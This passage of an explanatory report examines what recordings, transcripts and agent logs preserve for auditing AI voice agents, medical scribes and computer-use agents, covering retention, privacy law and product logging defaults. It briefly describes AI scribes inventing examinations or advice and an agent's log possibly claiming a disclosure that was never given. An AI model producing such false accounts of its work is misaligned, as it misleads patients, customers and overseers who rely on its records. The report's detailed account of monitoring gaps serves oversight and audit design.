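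If a failure doesn't show in the transcript, such as an agent rushing through the cancellation fee, the program is no more likely to flag it than random selection would be. If the program flags 2% of calls, it would flag one of the ten monthly failures about once every five months. A reviewer who listens only to flagged calls may never learn that this kind of failure exists.

An operator can guard against this by reserving some of the listening time for calls chosen at random from all calls. These also give a fair estimate of how often failures occur and how many the program misses. As the table shows, they are too few to measure a very rare failure, but they can reveal a common one that the program wasn't set up to detect.

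### Pausing the recording for card payments

A complete recording would sometimes break a security rule. The card industry's standard, PCI DSS, prohibits businesses that take payments from keeping a card's three- or four-digit security code after the payment is authorized, even if the code is encrypted. A recording of a customer reading out the code counts as a stored copy, so many call centers pause the recording while the customer gives the card details.

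An employee can pause the recording by hand, but may forget to pause or restart it. Software can do both automatically when the payment page opens and closes. Either way, the recording omits everything said during the pause. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 45-second pause leaves out about 110 words, and the boiler agent's terms took only 35. If the agent read out the $40 fee while the payment page was open, the recording wouldn't show whether the customer had heard about it.

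The simplest remedy is to state all the terms before the payment page opens. The log should also record the start, end and reason for each pause, so that an auditor can tell a deliberate gap from a fault. A firm can avoid the gap by having customers type their card details on the phone's keypad. Software masks the tones, so the recording continues without capturing the numbers, and the person or AI agent on the line doesn't hear them either.

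If a customer reads a card security code aloud to a voice agent, the code may end up in the speech recognizer's transcript, in the text of the tool call that makes the payment and in a screenshot of the payment page, even if the audio recording is paused. The ban on keeping the code applies to all of these copies. Keypad entry avoids most of them if the digits go straight to the payment company and the agent receives only a message that the payment succeeded or failed.

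## Meeting recorders and medical scribes: deleted audio, consent and privacy

Medical scribes are programs that listen to a patient's appointment and draft the doctor's note. Meeting recorders such as Otter, Fireflies and Granola do much the same for work calls. Hospitals that use scribes often delete the audio within weeks, whereas European investment firms have to keep recordings of client orders for at least five years. People rely on a short summary that a language model wrote, and the recording may be gone by the time someone questions the summary.

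### From the appointment to the signed note

A typical scribe produces a note in four steps:

1. It records the appointment.
2. A speech recognizer turns the audio into a transcript, and the software labels who said what.
3. A language model picks out what seems medically relevant and drafts a note.
4. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it, and the note enters the patient's record.

The hospital or the scribe's maker then deletes the audio and the transcript. UCLA Health keeps them for 14 days, and Microsoft's scribe, Dragon Copilot, keeps them for up to 90 days, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* In December 2025, Goodman and Morgan wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final. They based this estimate on conversations with colleagues because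 hospitals hadn't published their policies. *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a post by the prostate cancer support group IPCSG, summarizes their article.

Some errors in the draft are easier to notice than others. At a Dutch-speaking heart clinic, a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the same scribe once wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which could pass for real advice, after a patient had described their cancer history. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient with serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. The decision was to stop the drug, but a scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

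If nobody had caught that line, an auditor with only the note couldn't tell whether the doctor misspoke, the speech recognizer transcribed the words wrongly, or the language model misstated the decision in its summary. The table shows what each record would add.

| Question | Note only | Note and transcript | Note, transcript and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the summary change or drop something? | No way to tell | Yes, if the transcript is right | Yes |
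| Did the recognizer mishear a drug name? | Only if another record conflicts | Only if the text looks odd | Yes |
| Did the patient sound unsure? | No way to tell | Rarely | Yes |
| What did the label on the medicine box say? | Only if someone read it out | Only if someone read it out | Only if someone read it out |

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* that a note can record an answer to a question that never reached the patient. They scripted appointments in English and Spanish with 20 deliberate interpreter errors and played the recordings to two AI scribes. In one appointment, the doctor asked about both black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the red blood, and the patient answered no. Both scribes' notes recorded that the patient had no black stools.

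The scribes carried 55% and 60% of the interpreter's errors into their notes, or 45% and 55% excluding cases like the black stools. The scripts were few and the test dates from August 2025, so the exact rates matter less than how the errors were found. Rabotin and colleagues could find them because they knew what everyone had said. But they had only the scribes' final notes, not the intermediate transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether the speech recognizer had missed the Spanish or the language model had ignored it.

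A note can also include a standard examination that never took place or advice that was never given. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* calls this "hallucinated compliance". A voice agent's log entry that reads "disclosure given" could also be false, and an auditor can't check it against the call if nobody saved the recording.

### Counting errors with and without the recording

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In two months, 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of the drafts. They found that 18% of the rated drafts had omissions, 11.5% had invented content and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

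The doctors rated notes from their own appointments, typically about four hours later, by comparing them with what they remembered. A detail that both the scribe and the doctor had missed would not count as an omission, so the figures for omissions are probably too low, though the doctors may also have counted some differences in style.

In a separate sample of 960 notes, doctors made no edits to 143 (14.9%). They may have read these notes and found nothing to change, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported problems. If the unedited notes were no better than average, about eight would have contained a serious error. The true number is probably lower, since doctors have less reason to edit a good draft.

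British family doctors report similar problems. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey with 141 current users, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and found omissions in all of them.

Doctors' own notes have gaps too, and it isn't clear that AI scribes make records worse overall. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers scored 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments and gave the AI notes 37.1 out of 40 on average, against 34.6 for the doctors'. The AI notes were more thorough but slightly less accurate. However, TechTarget reports on a vendor-neutral study in which AI notes scored lower on several measures, including thoroughness. Scribes also create a recording that could be used to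 check the note from any one appointment, which a doctor typing from memory never had.

Even a perfect audio recording can lack details that were only visible. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which pharmacists wore camera glasses while acting out 100 interviews about patients' medicines. A scribe built on Google's Gemini model had to extract 2,160 details from the video and then from the audio alone. It omitted 10 details with video and 358 with audio alone. Its accuracy on the strength and form of the medicine was 97% with video and 28% with audio alone.

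The gap would be smaller in ordinary practice, because in the study the medicine boxes were always on hand and the researchers had tuned the scribe's instructions on video. But the scribe also saved selected frames and a transcript, from which a person could recover all 10 details it had missed.

### The case for deleting the audio

Deleting recordings limits how many a thief can steal. The pilot at Davis produced about 120 notes a day. At that rate, a breach would expose about 1,700 appointments if the hospital kept each recording for 14 days, and more than 300,000 if it kept them for seven years.

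Deleting the audio also reduces legal risk. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, a process called discovery. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that patients' lawyers could request audio and transcripts in a malpractice case, even if the hospital doesn't consider them part of the medical record. A transcript that differs from the signed note could hurt a doctor who did nothing wrong, since people speak less carefully than they write. Jim Flynn, a lawyer for health systems, warns that keeping too much also creates legal risk (Epstein Becker Green, *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*).

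This is the weakest reason to delete from the public's point of view. A recording that embarrasses a hospital may be the one an injured patient needs, and a recording can also clear a doctor. US courts also require a hospital to preserve a recording as evidence once the hospital expects a lawsuit over it.

A better reason is that patients may be less candid when they are recorded. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, discuss an invented patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms. The patient declines the scribe to avoid creating audio evidence of drug use, but gives in when the doctor seems to expect consent, and then never asks the question. Recording the appointment has made the medical record worse, because the most important fact, the drug use, is missing from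 every version of it.

Real patients have similar concerns. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self censor* (2026) reports a study in which 98.1% of patients considered it very important to know who could access recordings. Patients decide what to say during the appointment, so deleting the audio afterwards reduces self-censorship only if they already believe it will be deleted. The argument also depends on the subject, because a caller to a crisis line has far more to hold back than one who wants a boiler serviced.

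Health bodies and archives generally let organizations delete recordings. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises that once a professional has signed off the summary, the organization could delete the recording and transcript and keep only the summary, unless it needs them longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The US National Archives allows federal agencies to destroy meeting recordings once they have fully transcribed them, or once they have written the minutes if they made the recording for that purpose.

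NHS England's exception allows a compromise. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, point out that if the audio is deleted immediately, nobody can check the transcript against it later. They propose keeping the audio briefly, with restricted access, then deleting it and keeping pseudonymized transcripts, in which codes replace names. Nobody has yet tested this proposal at scale.

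Two weeks would be long enough to find common errors. If 5.3% of the drafts at Davis contained a serious error, a reviewer who compared 50 random drafts with their recordings would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. But if a patient learned months later that the note was wrong, the recording would already have been deleted.

### Who has to agree to a recording

US federal law lets people record conversations they take part in, unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Most states have similar rules, but roughly a dozen, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, require consent from everyone in the conversation.

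*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes the three parts of the California Invasion of Privacy Act that plaintiffs use against AI products.

| Section | What it prohibits without consent |
|---|---|
| 631 | Intercepting a communication while it is in transit |
| 632 | Recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation |
| 632.7 | Recording certain calls on cell phones and cordless phones |

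Plaintiffs can claim $5,000 per violation without showing that they lost any money. If a firm recorded 10,000 calls from Californians without valid consent, the theoretical total would be $50 million.

Businesses usually handle consent by announcing that they record calls, but the announcement may not cover who else receives the caller's words or how they use them. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman alleges that she phoned a Chipotle restaurant, reached a voice agent made by SoundHound, and heard that the call "will be recorded". She argues that this didn't tell her a separate AI company would receive her words and use them to improve its own models.

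Much depends on whether the agent's maker counts as an outsider to the call. Some judges treat the maker as an extension of the business, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes. Others count it as an outsider if it could use them, even if it doesn't. A federal judge in California took the stricter view in August 2025 in a case about a pizza-ordering agent, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). An operator that wants recordings for audits would be safer with an agent whose maker has no right or ability to use them for anything else.

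Consent to a recording for one purpose doesn't cover every other use. Gerke and Simon describe a chiropractor whose patients had agreed to be recorded for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in persuading patients to buy long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretap law. A firm that plans to review calls for faults in its agent should disclose that plan when it asks for consent.

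A firm that transcribes every call but saves no audio may still need consent, because Thompson objects to live transcription as well as to what the company did with the words afterwards. Once the firm has valid consent for both the transcription and the later use, saving the audio probably adds little to its duties under wiretap law.

### When a voice becomes a voiceprint

Meeting recorders have to work out who is speaking. Many measure features of each voice, and those measurements can amount to a voiceprint, which identifies a person much as a fingerprint does.

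Illinois regulates voiceprints under its Biometric Information Privacy Act. Fisher Phillips' *AI Meeting Tools Are the Latest Target of Illinois BIPA Class Actions* explains that a company must tell people in writing that it collects their biometric data and how long it will keep the data, and get their consent. It must also publish a policy for keeping and destroying the data. The law allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

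In *Delgado v. Meta*, a federal court in California refused to decide a voiceprint case in Meta's favor before trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes from the ruling that companies face legal risk if they process voices in ways that could identify people, even if they never identify anyone.

Misrai and colleagues explain that a voice recording counts as biometric data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, only if software processes it to identify a particular person. Telling speakers apart within one appointment doesn't by itself make the recording biometric data.

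The operator of a phone agent can mostly avoid making voiceprints. Its software generates the agent's speech and receives the caller's separately, so it can save each on its own track and label the speakers without measuring anyone's voice.

### The Otter and Fireflies lawsuits

In August 2025, Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued Otter.ai in federal court. He alleges that Otter's notetaker records private conversations in Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams without asking everyone's permission, and that Otter trains its software on them (Michigan Public, 2025). Other plaintiffs brought similar claims, and the court combined the cases.

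Otter argued that it only provides a service to the account holder and that nobody had suffered a concrete injury. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims proceed under federal wiretap law, the California act and the Illinois biometric law, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Some plaintiffs had also failed to show that they could reasonably expect privacy in their meetings, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

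At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law, so the ruling doesn't establish that Otter did what the plaintiffs allege. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that much of the ruling depended on the allegation that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own products. The ruling gives little guidance on keeping a recording so that the customer can check a summary, which is a different use.

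The Illinois cases against Fireflies.ai concern voiceprints. In a *Class Action Complaint* (2025), Katelin Cruz alleges that on 18 November 2025 she joined a virtual meeting of an Illinois organization where another participant had switched on Fireflies. She alleges that Fireflies analyzed her voice to distinguish her from the other speakers, without the written notice and consent that Illinois requires. Ethan Fricker filed a similar suit in Illinois, as Top Class Actions (2026) reported in March, and a separate case is pending in California. By the summer of 2026, no court had ruled on whether Fireflies broke the law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*. No ruling seems to have followed by early December.

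Granola is being sued over a meeting recorder that other participants can't see. It captures sound from the user's computer instead of sending a bot into the meeting. The plaintiff alleges that Granola advertises this as an advantage and leaves notices to other participants off by default. Visible bots give people a chance to object. Corporate lawyers have begun removing them before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026).

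In July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They have since amended their complaint.

### What European law asks of a recording

Under the GDPR and Britain's version of it, an organization needs a lawful basis for using personal data, and consent is one of six. NHS England expects hospitals to rely on their public task of providing care, so a doctor can use a scribe without asking for explicit consent, but has to tell the patient at the start and stop using it if the patient objects. For recordings used to audit care, Misrai and colleagues think explicit consent will often be necessary or the most suitable basis. A private company such as the heating firm would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the caller's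 interests.

Data minimization means an organization may collect only the data it needs for its purpose, and storage limitation means it may keep that data only as long as the purpose requires. Neither rule bans audio. The heating firm could argue that it needs the audio to check whether its agent rushes through the cancellation fee, because text can't show this. It would have a much weaker case for keeping it to check whether the agent booked the right day, because the booking system already records that.

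The GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of the data held about them, normally within a month. NHS England notes that this includes any audio and transcripts that still exist, and that the organization must pause deletion once a request arrives. Answering these requests takes work, but it lets callers check the company's account of a call.

The right to correct errors doesn't require anyone to alter a recording. If a doctor states the wrong diagnosis, the recording is still an accurate record of the mistake. NHS England advises organizations that keep such recordings to mark the information as wrong so that nobody relies on it. An auditor then still has the original evidence.

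### Screenshots and Microsoft's Recall

A text log of the boiler booking contains one customer's details. A screenshot of the same page may also show other customers' names in Friday's calendar, a pop-up message from a colleague, or a visible password. At one screenshot every four seconds, a six-minute booking produces 90 images, each of which could contain information unrelated to the task.

Microsoft ran into this problem with Recall, a Windows feature it announced in May 2024. (It is unrelated to the meeting-bot company Recall.ai.) Recall takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search it. Microsoft warned at the time that Recall would not hide passwords or account numbers unless the website or program already masked them.

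The snapshots stayed on the user's computer, but that did little to protect them from someone who broke into it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that Recall kept the extracted text in an ordinary database that malicious software could copy. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that copied it. Britain's data protection regulator asked Microsoft to explain its safeguards. Microsoft postponed the release in June 2024 and redesigned the feature before making it generally available in April 2025.

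| | As announced in May 2024 | As released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Opening the history | No separate check | The user confirms their identity with Windows Hello |
| Stored text and images | Readable once the user had logged in | Encrypted, and processed in an isolated part of memory |
| Passwords, card and ID numbers | Saved if they were visible | A filter tries to leave them out |

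The filter missed some sensitive data when Tom's Hardware tested a preview version in December 2024. The preview skipped the payment pages of two online shops but saved a card number typed into a text editor and a Social Security number in a loan form. A filter can recognize a payment page fairly easily, but people and agents also put sensitive data in places that are harder to recognize.

When one person in a conversation uses Recall, it can also save messages from people who never chose to turn it on, even if those messages were set to disappear. In May 2025, the developers of the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 version by default. They used a setting designed to protect copyrighted video because Microsoft had given them no better way to opt out. They warned that the block could interfere with screen readers.

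These fixes would leave gaps in an audit record. When Recall's filter detects sensitive information, it doesn't save the snapshot, and a blocked app appears as a blank window. If an agent's work were recorded this way, the record could lack an image of the page where the agent pays. In the boiler booking, that may be the page with the ticked box for the service plan.

### What each protection costs an auditor

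Some protections leave the evidence intact and others destroy part of it. The table sets out the main ones for calls and screens.

| Protection | What it guards against | What an auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Theft of the stored files | Nothing, unless someone loses the key |
| Restricted access | Curious or careless staff | Nothing from the record, but fewer people can look for problems |
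| Masking the reviewer's copy | Reviewers learning private details | Little, because the original still exists |
| Masking before saving | Anyone ever obtaining the detail | The detail, and anything else the mask covers |
| Disguising the caller's voice | Someone recognizing the caller | Probably some of the tone |
| Saving only the agent's audio | Exposure of the caller's voice | The caller's hesitation and interruptions |
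| Keeping only a pseudonymized transcript | Exposure of voices and names | The sound, and any way to check the words |
| Short retention | Large breaches and later legal demands | Everything about problems that surface late |

Encryption and restricted access are the obvious first steps because they leave the record complete. But they don't protect recordings from a court order, and a company can still misuse recordings it can open. Masking the reviewer's copy has the same limits, and it isn't enough for card security codes, which the company isn't allowed to keep in any copy after the payment.

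Masking a private detail before saving works best when its exact location is known. The heating firm could cover the card field on its own payment page and leave the rest visible, including the box for the service plan. On another company's website, it would have to rely on a filter that detects likely private details. A log of what the filter covered and when would at least let an auditor distinguish a masked area from a blank page.

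Saving only the agent's audio is an attractive way to check the agent's delivery. Reviewers could hear the agent rush through the cancellation fee, and the caller's voice wouldn't be kept, although the agent may repeat her name and address. Reviewers couldn't hear whether she sounded unsure when she said okay.

Goodman and Morgan suggest permanently removing identities from transcripts, which would let researchers measure how often scribes make mistakes. This wouldn't help a patient in a dispute, because nobody could find that patient's transcript. Gerke and Simon also warn that people can sometimes re-identify such data by combining it with other records.

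The right retention period depends on how long people take to notice a problem. If the heating firm deleted audio after 14 days, it would still have the call when the woman disputes a late-cancellation fee for Friday's appointment. It would probably have deleted the call by the time she notices a second $15 charge for the service plan. If it kept audio for 90 days, it could check whether the agent had mentioned the plan. It could also pause deletion for any call that someone complains about, much as hospitals must after an access request.

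Keeping audio only for calls that a transcript monitor flags saves space and reduces risk, but it discards the only evidence of any harm that the transcripts of unflagged calls don't show. Keeping audio from a random sample of unflagged calls for as long as the flagged audio would preserve some of that evidence without keeping every caller's voice.

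## What current agent products and AI laws keep

If the heating firm bought its agent instead of building one, the firm's records would depend at first on the product's default settings. One product deletes its detailed log after seven days. Another keeps some transcripts for six years and others indefinitely, but its export contains no images.

### Screenshots in Copilot Studio and ChatGPT

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents, including computer-use agents. By default, Microsoft logs the type, coordinates and time of every action, with a screenshot for each step. The log also lists the websites and programs the agent opened, the credentials it used and how often it asked a person for help. A reviewer can replay the screenshots to see what the agent clicked on, which is hard to tell from coordinates alone.

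This advanced log lasts seven days unless an administrator changes the setting. The longest fixed period is 33,554,432 minutes, or about 64 years, and administrators can also choose to keep logs forever. They can leave screenshots out of the advanced log, but Copilot Studio still saves them in a separate transcript of each run. A firm that switches screenshots off for privacy is therefore still storing them, and an auditor who finds none in the advanced log should ask for the transcript.

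ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since retired, worked in a virtual browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent's screenshots stayed in the user's chat history until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI then removed them within 90 days. The agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, for example to type a password.

Employers can export records of how their staff use ChatGPT through OpenAI's Compliance API, a connection for audit and legal software. The export included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions, so a company's auditors had only the chat, while the employee could look through the screenshots and delete them.

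OpenAI now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which can operate a browser in the cloud and keep working after the user closes their computer. It asks for confirmation in the chat before it makes a booking or a payment, so the chat should contain the request and the user's answer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives no retention period for screenshots.

OpenAI keeps compliance logs for only 30 days, according to its *Compliance API documentation*. Customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans can download the logs, and those who want to keep them longer have to download them regularly.

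Accounts differ on what these logs contain. *Securing ChatGPT Work* (July 2026), a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, cites an OpenAI FAQ for the claim that they hold prompts and responses but no files, actions or tool calls. Elastic, whose software collects and searches logs, lists eight types of log it can import from OpenAI, including requests from ChatGPT to connected apps and tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI may have added some of these after July, or the FAQ may have described only part of the system. Neither account mentions browser clicks or screenshots among the exported records, so a company that needs them should run a test task and check whether the logs include them.

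### Cowork's missing sessions

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work such as handling files and spreadsheets. In February 2026, Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance*, an unofficial guide for administrators, warned that Anthropic's audit tools for large companies did not capture Cowork sessions. Companies could export employees' ordinary chats with Claude but not the sessions in which Claude acted for them.

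Anthropic later extended its Compliance API to Cowork and the coding agent Claude Code. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates coverage of Claude Code on developers' own machines to 11 August. Anthropic's announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, described the release as a beta that would provide prompts, responses and tool activity, with some of the content "captured as transcript text". The Cowork coverage has since left beta, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, the Chinese edition of its FAQ.

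The export does not include screenshots. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, transcripts of sessions that ran on the user's computer have a placeholder for each image, while transcripts of sessions that ran in the cloud omit images altogether. An auditor can tell from a placeholder that the agent received an image at that point.

The transcript of a session on the user's computer leaves out several other things an auditor might want:

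- The model's written reasoning never appears.
- The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for the session, never appears either. A marker takes its place.
- The query for a web search appears, but a placeholder replaces the results.
- If the user cancels a reply partway through, the log omits the reply, including any part the user had already read.

The canceled reply is the reverse of an interrupted phone call, where the log may contain words the caller never heard.

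Anthropic builds these transcripts from the requests that reach its servers, so they show what the user asked Claude to do and what Claude returned, "not what occurred on the device". If Claude runs a command that deletes a folder, the log contains the command and any text that came back, but no separate check that the folder is gone.

By default, the transcripts also cut off each tool input or result after 10,000 bytes. If the boiler agent read the booking page as text, the ticked box for the service plan could be in the part that was cut. An auditor can ask for up to about a megabyte of each input or result, which would probably recover it. If the agent worked from a screenshot instead, the auditor can't recover the ticked box from the export.

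Anthropic keeps transcripts from users' computers for six years by default, or 30 days for organizations that use its settings for US health-privacy law. A customer organization can set a different period. Cloud sessions have no default limit, but if a user deletes one, the organization can't recover its transcript through the Compliance API. Anthropic captures transcripts from users' computers only if the organization has turned on the Compliance API, and sessions that ended before then are missing.

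### Approvals and times in Cowork's records

The timestamps in a Cowork transcript are too coarse to time an approval. All messages from one request to the model share a single time. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to fix a failing software test, and the request and Claude's first reply are both stamped 14:02:11. The file Claude then reads and Claude's final answer are stamped 14:02:38. The 27 seconds in between could include writing the reply, waiting for the user's permission and reading the file, in any proportion.

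Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a separate, more detailed stream of Cowork events that a company can send to its own monitoring software as they happen. (OpenTelemetry is a common format for such data.) For each action, the stream records whether the user approved it, the user rejected it or existing permissions allowed it automatically. It therefore includes rejected actions, which a list of completed actions would omit.

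Anthropic's list of fields also includes durations for model requests and tool calls. Suppose that in the 27-second example the model took 6 seconds and reading the file took 1. If both timestamps mark the start of a request, the user had at most 20 seconds to consider any approval. The actual time could be much shorter, because the list has no field for when the approval prompt appeared.

An administrator has to set up this stream before it records anything. Even then, current versions leave out the text of prompts, replies and tool inputs unless the company changes a second setting, and they always leave it out for sessions started on the web or a phone. With the default settings, an auditor might learn that a user approved a tool at 14:02:30 but not what the tool was about to do. The Compliance API transcript would usually supply the missing text, so a company that wants to audit approvals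 needs both records.

Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, has a similar default. Its exports label each event as a user message, an agent reply, a tool call or a tool result, but include the content only if the customer requests it.

### Sound in LiveKit's records

Voice platforms are more likely to keep sound. LiveKit's *Agent Observability* offers audio recordings synchronized with the transcript, along with a trace of each turn. It also reports how long the speech recognizer, the language model and the speech synthesizer each took, and how the software detected the end of a turn. A reviewer could hear the boiler agent rush through the cancellation fee and check whether the silence afterwards came from the caller or from slow software.

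Developers using LiveKit have to switch recording on for a project and can switch it off for individual sessions. LiveKit deletes the data after 30 days, though developers can export the audio and video to their own storage. It charges for recordings by the minute, which gives developers a reason to record less.

The table shows what each product keeps by default once the relevant logging is on.

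| Record | Words and actions | Images or sound | Times | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, advanced log | Instructions, actions and click coordinates | Screenshots | Each action | 7 days |
| ChatGPT agent (retired), user's history | Messages and browsing history | Screenshots | Not documented | Until the user deleted the chat, then up to 90 days |
| Cowork on the user's computer, Compliance API | Prompts, replies, tool calls and text results | None, with placeholders | Shared by all messages from one model request | 6 years |
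| Cowork in the cloud, Compliance API | Prompts, replies, tool calls and text results | None | Each message, sometimes slightly out of order | No default limit |
| LiveKit Agent Observability | Transcript, logs and traces | Audio | Delays within each turn | 30 days |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or sorts emergency calls. Three articles divide the work:

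- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control.
- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization using the system, to keep the logs under its control.

Both have to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The default periods for Copilot Studio's advanced log and for LiveKit are too short, so a deployer using either product for high-risk work would have to lengthen the period, export the data or keep another adequate log. Cowork's six years would be long enough, but wouldn't make up for any content missing from its log.

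Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires event logs that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, support the provider's monitoring after the sale and let the deployer monitor how the system operates. The Act doesn't define an event or list the channels to record. A text log could serve those purposes for an agent that screens written job applications. It is less likely to be enough for a voice agent that sorts emergency calls, because the sound of a call can reveal danger that a transcript would miss. The wording of Article 12 doesn't settle whether such an agent's log can consist of a transcript and the priority assigned to each call. A provider could argue that this is enough, and a regulator could answer that such a log can't identify the most serious risk.

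The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Logs of these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. That input may well be an image, so lawmakers were willing to require more than text where they thought a particular record necessary, but they made no similar list for speech or screens.

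These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

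The boiler agent would probably never be covered, because booking a service visit isn't a high-risk use. The Act does require people to be told they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious, but that rule doesn't require a recording of the announcement.

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 12, although some industries have their own record-keeping rules, such as the call-recording duty for futures brokers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It doesn't require businesses that deploy agents to log the agents' sessions.

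### The logging standard

A technical standard could fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have been developing ISO/IEC 24970 on logging in AI systems, and put a draft to a vote of national standards bodies in 2025. It covers general capabilities and requirements for logging, and defines a common structure for describing events, called an information model. Operators are meant to use it alongside their own risk assessment. A standard this general is more likely to make logs easier to compare than to settle whether the heating firm should keep audio.

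A company that follows a European version of a standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act only if the European Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Even then, the standard would be voluntary, and a company could show compliance in another way.

### What an outside auditor could reconstruct

Suppose the heating firm runs its phone calls through LiveKit and its bookings through a Copilot Studio agent, with recording turned on and the default retention periods. The customer complains after five days, and the firm gives an outside auditor everything it has. The auditor can hear how fast the agent read the terms and how the caller answered. The screenshots show the agent clicking "Confirm" but not the ticked box. However, the firm's booking system shows a service plan the customer didn't have the day before.

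The auditor still has to match the call to the clicks. The two products keep separate logs with their own session numbers, so the firm would have to save a shared identifier, such as the booking number, in both. Without one, the auditor could try to match the entries by time, but that gets unreliable when one agent handles many bookings at once.

If the customer complains after six weeks, LiveKit will have deleted the audio and Microsoft's advanced log will be gone. The Copilot Studio transcript may survive because it is stored separately, and the booking system will still show the plan. The auditor could establish that she is paying for the plan and perhaps how the agent placed the order, but not how the agent sounded on the phone.

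If the firm had used Cowork for the bookings, the tool calls would still be available, in order, after six weeks. An auditor could probably tell which website the agent used and what it reported, but wouldn't have the screenshots it worked from. If the firm had also given its agent a video avatar, neither set of products would show what the customer saw unless the firm had exported the video.

Outside auditors also depend on the company for access. Article 21 of the AI Act lets public authorities demand the logs that the provider of a high-risk system controls, but it gives private auditors no such right. Unlike the British financial rule, the Act's logging articles don't require that the original record be impossible to alter or delete. OpenAI describes its compliance logs as append-only, which offers some protection, but an auditor who receives a copy downloaded by the company must still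 trust that the company handled it properly.

A missing record can also be hard to interpret. According to Anthropic, the Compliance API returns the same "not found" response in four cases when an auditor requests a Cowork session from a user's computer: the session never existed, its retention period has ended, the company had an agreement that Anthropic store nothing, or the auditor's access key doesn't cover it. If the company regularly exports its list of sessions, an auditor can at least tell whether the session once existed.

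## Choosing which channels to record, and what it costs

An operator can change most of these defaults, so the heating firm has to decide which records are worth keeping. Storage is a small part of the cost. Having people or programs examine the records usually costs far more.

### Storing an hour of each channel

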